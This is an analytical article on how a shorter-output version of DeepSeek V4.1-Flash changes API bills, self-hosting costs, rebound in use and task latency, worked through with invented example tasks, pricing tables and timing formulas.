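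| Turns | Bill | Saving from half the output per turn | Saving from half the turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 cents | 24% | 40% |
| 50 | 6.1 cents | 27% | 52% |
| 100 | 14.3 cents | 26% | 57% |
| 200 | 37.3 cents | 24% | 62% |

If the model writes half as much at each turn, the bill falls by about a quarter at any of these task lengths. Halving the number of turns saves more as the task gets longer.

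With DeepSeek's cache, input accounts for only 51 per cent of the cost of the 50-turn task. *The Harness Effect* (2026) reports that agents in production read about 100 tokens for each one they write, and argues that input therefore accounts for nearly the whole bill. The 50-turn task has almost the same ratio, 94 to 1, and input would be 96 per cent of its cost without a cache. Because the cache reduces input's share of the cost, shorter outputs are worth more on DeepSeek's API than on one where cached text is relatively expensive.

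exe.dev's blog post *expensively quadratic* estimates that rereading cached text probably dominates a coding agent's costs by the time the conversation reaches 50,000 tokens. That is plausible for some models. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, lists Claude Opus 5 at $0.50 per million tokens for cache hits, $5 for other input and $25 for output. At those prices, cache hits make up half the cost of a turn like the ones in the example once there are 70,000 cached tokens, compared with 300,000 on DeepSeek's API.

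A better model could plausibly take fewer turns. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software repairs. On average, Kimi-K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models that used the fewest tokens opened and edited fewer files. In several of the more expensive models, about half of these actions repeated work on the same file. Much of an expensive model's bill may therefore come from repeated work, which shorter reasoning alone would not fix.

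Extra turns can also cancel a saving. In one set of Claude Code tests by Weinberger and Hozez, the strongest compression removed 38 per cent of the tool output, but the bill rose by 7 per cent. They found that compression could make an agent search again, run more tests or take extra turns. Those tests shortened the model's input rather than its output, but terse reasoning could have a similar effect if it led to more mistakes. In the invented task, a model that wrote half as much per turn but needed 66 turns instead of 50 would save nothing.

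Without turn counts from DeepSeek, customers have to check their own logs to see which column of the first table is closer to what happened. If calls per task have stayed the same, the 27 per cent figure is the better guide for a task like this one, even if output has halved.

### Other ways to lower the bill

Moving work from peak to off-peak hours saves 50 per cent, whatever the mix of tokens. For the 50-turn task, which costs 12.3 cents at peak, waiting a few hours can save more than halving each output does. The two savings multiply, so a peak-time customer who got both would pay 4.45 cents, or 64 per cent less.

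Few customers can save the full 50 per cent, because some of their work already runs off-peak. If a service runs evenly through the week, moving all its peak work to off-peak hours would save 17 per cent. An office in Beijing that uses the model evenly from 9:00 to 18:00 on weekdays would save 44 per cent, but its staff would have to wait until lunch or the evening for results.

Caching saves much more, although most agents already benefit from it. It cuts the price of each cached token by a factor of 50. The input cost of the 50-turn task falls by a factor of only 22, from 70 cents to 3.1 cents, because some of the text is always new and so isn't cached. Including output, the task would cost 73 cents without a cache.

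A customer can therefore lose the benefit of shorter outputs through one mistake with the cache. Suppose the model writes half as much per turn, but at turn 40 the harness changes a word in the first line of the history. About 115,000 tokens that would have been cache hits become misses, which adds 1.7 cents and cancels the saving from halving the output. Anyone whose bill did not fall after 17 October should check the number of cache misses before concluding that 1017 writes as much as the September version.

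Lowering the reasoning effort from 100 to 25 cut output by about 60 per cent in DeepSeek's tests. On the invented task, this would reduce the bill by 33 per cent if the number of turns stayed the same, not counting the cost of any extra failures.

Switching to another model may also lower the bill, depending on the work. According to Yotta Labs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs, per million tokens, $0.10 for input, $0.01 for cached input and $0.50 for output. With the same token counts, the chat call would cost $0.0022, less than on DeepSeek's API at any hour. The agent task would cost $0.082, between DeepSeek's off-peak and peak prices. But a different model would not use the same number of tokens, so these figures only compare the price structures.

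### Running the weights on rented or owned hardware

Someone who runs the open weights pays for machines by the hour, so using fewer tokens does not automatically lower the bill. The operator saves only by renting fewer machines, renting them for less time or serving more people with the same ones. A company with ten servers might be able to give up three, but a company with one still needs it, because the weights have to fit in memory however short the answers are.

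The cost per token depends on how busy the machine is:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000.

vLLM's guide gives speeds for the September version on a workstation with one Nvidia GB300 chip. It generated 90.5 tokens per second for a single request and about 420 in total for 16 requests at once. If the machine cost $5 an hour, an invented price, a million output tokens would cost $15.30 with one request at a time and $3.30 with 16. Even the lower figure is more than five times DeepSeek's off-peak price. This is an unfavourable case, since the workstation has to keep some of the weights in slower memory, and large clusters are far more efficient.

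Shorter outputs can raise the cost per token on such a machine, because fewer requests run at once if they finish sooner and no new ones replace them. With eight requests at once, the workstation generated 302 tokens per second, so each token would cost 39 per cent more than with 16. The operator benefits only by filling the free capacity or shutting some of it down.

Serving each user faster also raises the cost per token. SemiAnalysis, a research company that benchmarks AI hardware, estimated that serving the larger V4-Pro on Nvidia's GB200 systems costs $0.008 per million tokens at 100 tokens per second per user and $0.17 at 200. When outputs are shorter, users have less text to wait for, so an operator could generate it more slowly and save money, even on the same number of machines.

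Self-hosting also changes the relative cost of input and output. DeepSeek states that V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion of its weights to process an input token and 16 billion to generate an output token. Counting only this computation, output accounts for 80 per cent of the chat call and 46 per cent of the agent task, close to its 89 and 49 per cent shares of the API bill. Output's share of machine time is probably higher, because hardware usually generates text less efficiently than it reads it. Halving output may therefore free more capacity than its share of computation implies.

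Whether renting a server is cheaper than using the API depends on how many tasks the server completes. If a suitable eight-chip server rented for $24 an hour, again an invented price, it would have to complete 391 of the 50-turn tasks every hour to match DeepSeek's off-peak price. Halving the output per turn would make each task cost less on the API, so the server would have to complete 539 an hour, though it could also complete more because each task would involve less work. But a server that sits idle for two-thirds of the day has to complete three times as many tasks per hour when it is busy, and shorter outputs make idle time more likely.

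### Whether cheaper tasks lead to more use

A common reply to claims of savings is that people use more of something when it gets cheaper, which economists call rebound. They call it the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the whole saving. If 1017 makes a task 27 per cent cheaper, a customer would have to run 38 per cent more tasks for their total bill to stay the same. If the task becomes 52 per cent cheaper, they would have to run 110 per cent more.

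Evidence that this happens with AI is mostly indirect. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that total use grew while API prices fell sharply, which is consistent with a rebound. But models also improved over the same period and more people started using agents, so use would probably have grown even at constant prices. The trend alone can't show how much of the growth came from lower prices.

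*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that a 1 per cent fall in price raises token use by 1.42 per cent. This figure comes from a simulation in which prices suddenly halve, so it reflects the simulation's assumptions about demand, not measurements of real customers. If the number of tasks responded to cost per task in the same way, a 27 per cent saving per task would lead to 58 per cent more tasks and a 14 per cent higher total bill. Total output tokens would still fall by 21 per cent, because each task would use half as many.

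The extra use may also come from longer reasoning on the same tasks. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that demand for deeper reasoning rises as the cost per token falls. A V4.1-Flash customer who saves money with 1017 could easily raise the effort setting or let the agent start more helpers. This could explain why a bill stays flat when the number of tasks hasn't changed.

Rebound is likely to be small in many uses. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which discusses AI systems that evaluate other work, argues that rebound requires unmet demand and depends on the other costs of using the result. Those costs can be much larger than the cost of the tokens. If a worker on $30 an hour spends five minutes checking each agent task, the check costs $2.50 and the tokens 6 cents. Making the tokens 27 per cent cheaper lowers the combined cost by less than 1 per cent, which is unlikely to make many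 new tasks worthwhile. Similarly, a company that processes a fixed number of invoices each night has no reason to process more. Rebound is more likely where nobody checks each result. For example, a company could run automatic tests on every change to its software instead of once a day.

A higher bill is also not necessarily a loss, since the customer gets the extra work. To tell whether the saving was offset by a rebound in use or the cost per task never fell, the customer needs to record the number of tasks separately from the cost of each. Many companies don't seem to keep such records. Franzen cites a July 2026 survey of 170 companies with more than 100 employees, in which only 47 per cent said they rigorously tracked what they spent on AI computing and what they got for it.

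## Calculating the time saved

The model generates tokens in sequence, so generating half as many takes about half as long. But an agent also spends time waiting for the model to start and for its tools to finish. At the speed that Artificial Analysis measured for 1017, halving the output of each turn would shorten the previous section's 50-turn task by about a quarter, while halving the number of turns would shorten it by half.

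### Reading and writing

Every call to the model has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the input that is not yet in the cache. Prefill and any time in a queue make up most of the wait for the first output token.

The wait for the first output token can be short even for a long input, if most of the input is cached. Umans' *DeepSeek V4 Flash: when model, silicon and serving align*, a blog post about running the older model, describes a session of 446,000 tokens to which the user added a few hundred more. The first output token arrived after about 1.5 seconds.

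In the second phase, called decode, the model writes its output. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that decode time grows in proportion to the length of the output. Reasoning comes before the answer, so a chat user has to wait for all of it.

For an agent that takes its turns one after another, the total is

time = n × (f + w ÷ s + u),

where n is the number of turns, f the wait for the first token, w the output tokens per turn, s the speed in tokens per second and u the time the tools take per turn.

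Suppose that in each turn of the 50-turn task, the first token takes 1 second to arrive, the model writes 1,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second, and the tools take 4 seconds. Each turn lasts 15 seconds, and the task takes 750 seconds. If the model writes 500 tokens per turn, the task takes 500 seconds, a third less. If it writes 1,000 tokens per turn but needs only 25 turns, the task takes 375 seconds.

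Halving the turns saves this much only if the tools also do half as much work. If they still need 200 seconds in total, the task takes 475 seconds, a saving of 37 per cent.

If sub-agents work in parallel, the wait lasts until the slowest one finishes, so shorter outputs from the others would lower the bill without saving time.

### Measured speeds

Artificial Analysis measured 230 tokens per second for 1017 at maximum effort in the weeks after its release. The test probably used DeepSeek's own API, since the listed prices match DeepSeek's peak rates. ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) reports a slower speed for another host, Relace, which generated 131 tokens per second on 18 October and returned the first token after 0.69 seconds. That test used about 10,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens.

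The same weights can run much faster. Vercel's 7 November announcement, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 Ultrafast now available on AI Gateway*, advertises over 1,000 tokens per second from the host Fireworks.

The table applies these speeds to the 50-turn task, keeping the 1-second wait and 4 seconds of tool time.

| Tokens per second | Original task | Half the output per turn | Half the turns |
|---|---|---|---|
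| 100, assumed | 750 seconds | 500 seconds (−33%) | 375 seconds (−50%) |
| 131, Relace, 18 October | 632 seconds | 441 seconds (−30%) | 316 seconds (−50%) |
| 230, Artificial Analysis, after release | 467 seconds | 359 seconds (−23%) | 234 seconds (−50%) |
| 1,000, Fireworks, 7 November | 300 seconds | 275 seconds (−8%) | 150 seconds (−50%) |

Shorter outputs save less time when the model writes faster. At 1,000 tokens per second, writing takes only 1 of the 6 seconds in each turn.

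Switching hosts can save more time than switching versions. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 15 endpoints for the September version. Their average wait for the first token of the answer, after any reasoning, ranged from 6 to 187 seconds. Halving the reasoning could at most roughly halve that wait.

Speeds also change over time. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that the speed of a single session on one Nvidia rack rose from 596 to 848 tokens per second in about a month. According to the article, the cause is unknown, and the figures don't measure how much the rack can generate for many users at once.

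### Fewer tokens or faster tokens

Artificial Analysis also counted the tokens both versions generated at maximum effort on the same edition of its Intelligence Index. According to its *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)*, the September version generated 253 million. 1017 generated 210 million, or 17 per cent fewer, and scored 45, compared with 39 for the September version.

This is the most direct outside evidence that 1017 writes less, but the reduction is much smaller than 50 per cent, and average cost per task fell only from 27 to 26 cents. Part of the difference in tokens may also come from changes to the tests. Artificial Analysis has updated two of the ten tests but may have kept the September version's old token counts for them, since its *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* gives the same 253 million for an earlier edition of the tests.

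On the same pages, the September version's speed is 194 tokens per second in the earlier reading and 209 in the later one. The 230 for 1017 is 10 per cent above the later figure, but the September version's speed varied by nearly as much between the two readings. The increase for 1017 could be due to the new weights or to lighter server load.

At 209 tokens per second, the original 50-turn task takes 489 seconds. Writing 17 per cent less at each turn reduces that to 449 seconds, while raising the speed to 230 tokens per second without writing less reduces it to 467 seconds. Both changes together reduce it to 430 seconds, a saving of 12 per cent. About two-thirds of the saving comes from writing fewer tokens, which is the only one of the two changes that also lowers the bill.

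Customers can distinguish shorter outputs from faster generation by streaming the output and logging when the first and last tokens arrive. Dividing the number of output tokens by the time between those two arrivals gives the generation speed. If the speed hasn't changed but calls finish sooner, the model is writing less or starting earlier.

Published response times are less useful for calculating the time saved. Artificial Analysis lists an "end-to-end response time" of 12.9 seconds for a 500-token answer from the September version. At the measured speed, that leaves time for about 2,000 reasoning tokens. The figures for Inkling, a different company's model, also imply 2,000, so the measure seems to assume a fixed amount of reasoning. If so, it would not show the time saved by a version that reasoned half as long.

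Times per task are also hard to compare. Artificial Analysis first listed the September version at 414 seconds per task and later at 312, with the same average of 89,000 output tokens. In late November, it listed 1017 at 13.9 minutes (834 seconds) at maximum effort. By then it had changed both its tests and the way it calculated the time, so these figures don't show that 1017 is nearly three times slower.

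### What V4.1-Flash already had in September

Several features of the September version reduce the time or memory needed per token, but not the number of tokens.

The model has 40 layers, the stages of computation that process each token. DeepSeek divided them into an encoder and a decoder of 20 layers each. Most input tokens go only through the encoder, which supplies the information that the decoder needs for its keys and values. The last 128 input tokens also go through the decoder. This nearly halves the computation for processing input, which is why the model uses 8 billion weights per input token but 16 billion per output token.

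The saving matters most for long inputs that are not in the cache, such as a new report, and less for an agent that adds 2,000 new tokens per turn. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026), a post by HelixML, which plans to host the model, warns that these weight counts don't measure speed. Writing a token usually takes far more than twice as long as reading one.

The compressed KV cache also helps, because a smaller cache is quicker to load and leaves room for more requests in a chip's memory. By the end of the 50-turn task, the context is 170,000 tokens long. At 890 bytes per token, its cache takes up about 150 megabytes, compared with about 600 megabytes for V4-Flash.

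The model should also slow down only slightly as the history grows. According to DeepSeek, the computation for each output token rises by a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million. It is therefore reasonable to approximate all 50 turns with one speed.

DSpark, the speculative-decoding component, speeds up writing. If the third of its five drafted tokens is wrong, the main model keeps the first two, replaces the third and discards the rest. The average time per token is

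(drafting time + checking time) ÷ tokens gained per round.

Suppose drafting takes 2 milliseconds and a pass through the main model takes 10. Without drafting, the model writes 100 tokens per second. With drafting, each round takes 12 milliseconds. If a round yields three tokens, the time per token falls to 4 milliseconds and the speed rises to 250 tokens per second. The rule for accepting drafts doesn't change the probabilities of the main model's output, so the text is just as long on average.

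In DeepSeek's live service, V4-Flash ran 60 to 85 per cent faster for each user with DSpark than with an earlier drafting method, while the servers' total output stayed the same. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that DSpark was also faster than an older method on a different model with 285 billion weights.

The gain depends on how predictable the text is. When Cheng and colleagues tested DSpark on a small Qwen model, drafting seven tokens at a time, each round yielded 5.1 tokens on code and 3.5 on chat. A coding agent may run faster than a chat on the same server, and a speed measured on one kind of text may not apply to another.

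### When users would notice little

When tools are slow, shorter outputs may barely shorten the task. If each turn of the 50-turn task ends with a test run that takes a minute, the task lasts about 54 minutes at 230 tokens per second, and halving the output saves less than two minutes. Similarly, in the hands-on test of the preview, the puzzle game's extra tool time outweighed the time saved on writing.

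Queues also reduce the percentage of time saved. If each call waits an extra 10 seconds for a free server, halving the output shortens the original task by 11 per cent instead of 23. Queues are most likely at peak hours, when DeepSeek charges double, presumably because demand is higher.

Shortening an already short answer saves little time. With reasoning off, 1017 on DeepSeek's API took an average of 0.92 seconds to begin its answer in late November. At 230 tokens per second, a 60-token reply then takes about a quarter of a second to write, so halving its length saves roughly an eighth of a second.

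Chat users are more likely to notice shorter reasoning than shorter answers. In the same tests, the answer began after about 20 seconds at "high" effort and 42 seconds at "max", so halving the reasoning would save roughly 10 seconds at "high" and 20 at "max". Once the answer starts, it appears faster than most people can read, so shortening it makes less difference to the wait.

### Why shorter outputs free server capacity

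A server can process only a limited number of requests at once, and each request takes up capacity until the model finishes writing its response. If 20 requests arrive every second and each response takes 10 seconds to write, about 200 requests are running at any time. Cutting the writing time to 5 seconds reduces that to about 100, so the same machines can serve more customers.

When requests queue, shorter outputs also shorten the wait, which can save customers more time than the reduction in their own outputs. For 16 agents sharing two AMD MI355X chips, vLLM recommends running at most four requests at once and letting the rest queue. Suppose 16 requests arrive together under that limit and each takes 10 seconds to write. The last four start after 30 seconds and finish after 40. If every output is half as long, they start after 15 seconds and finish after 20. Those customers save 20 seconds,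 of which 15 come from the shorter wait and 5 from their own shorter outputs.

Waits could have shortened in a similar way on DeepSeek's API, because every customer using `deepseek-flash` moved to 1017 on the same day. But they might not have if DeepSeek used the spare capacity to take on more customers or run fewer machines. DeepSeek processes prompts and generates outputs on separate servers, so shorter outputs mainly reduce the load on the servers that generate them. The servers that process prompts still handle the same number of calls unless agents also take fewer turns.

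Spare capacity can also speed up token generation. Rejected drafts waste capacity that other requests could use, so DSpark checks more drafted tokens when the load falls, and each round then yields more tokens. This may explain some of the rise from 209 to 230 tokens per second, though ordinary changes in traffic could also explain it.
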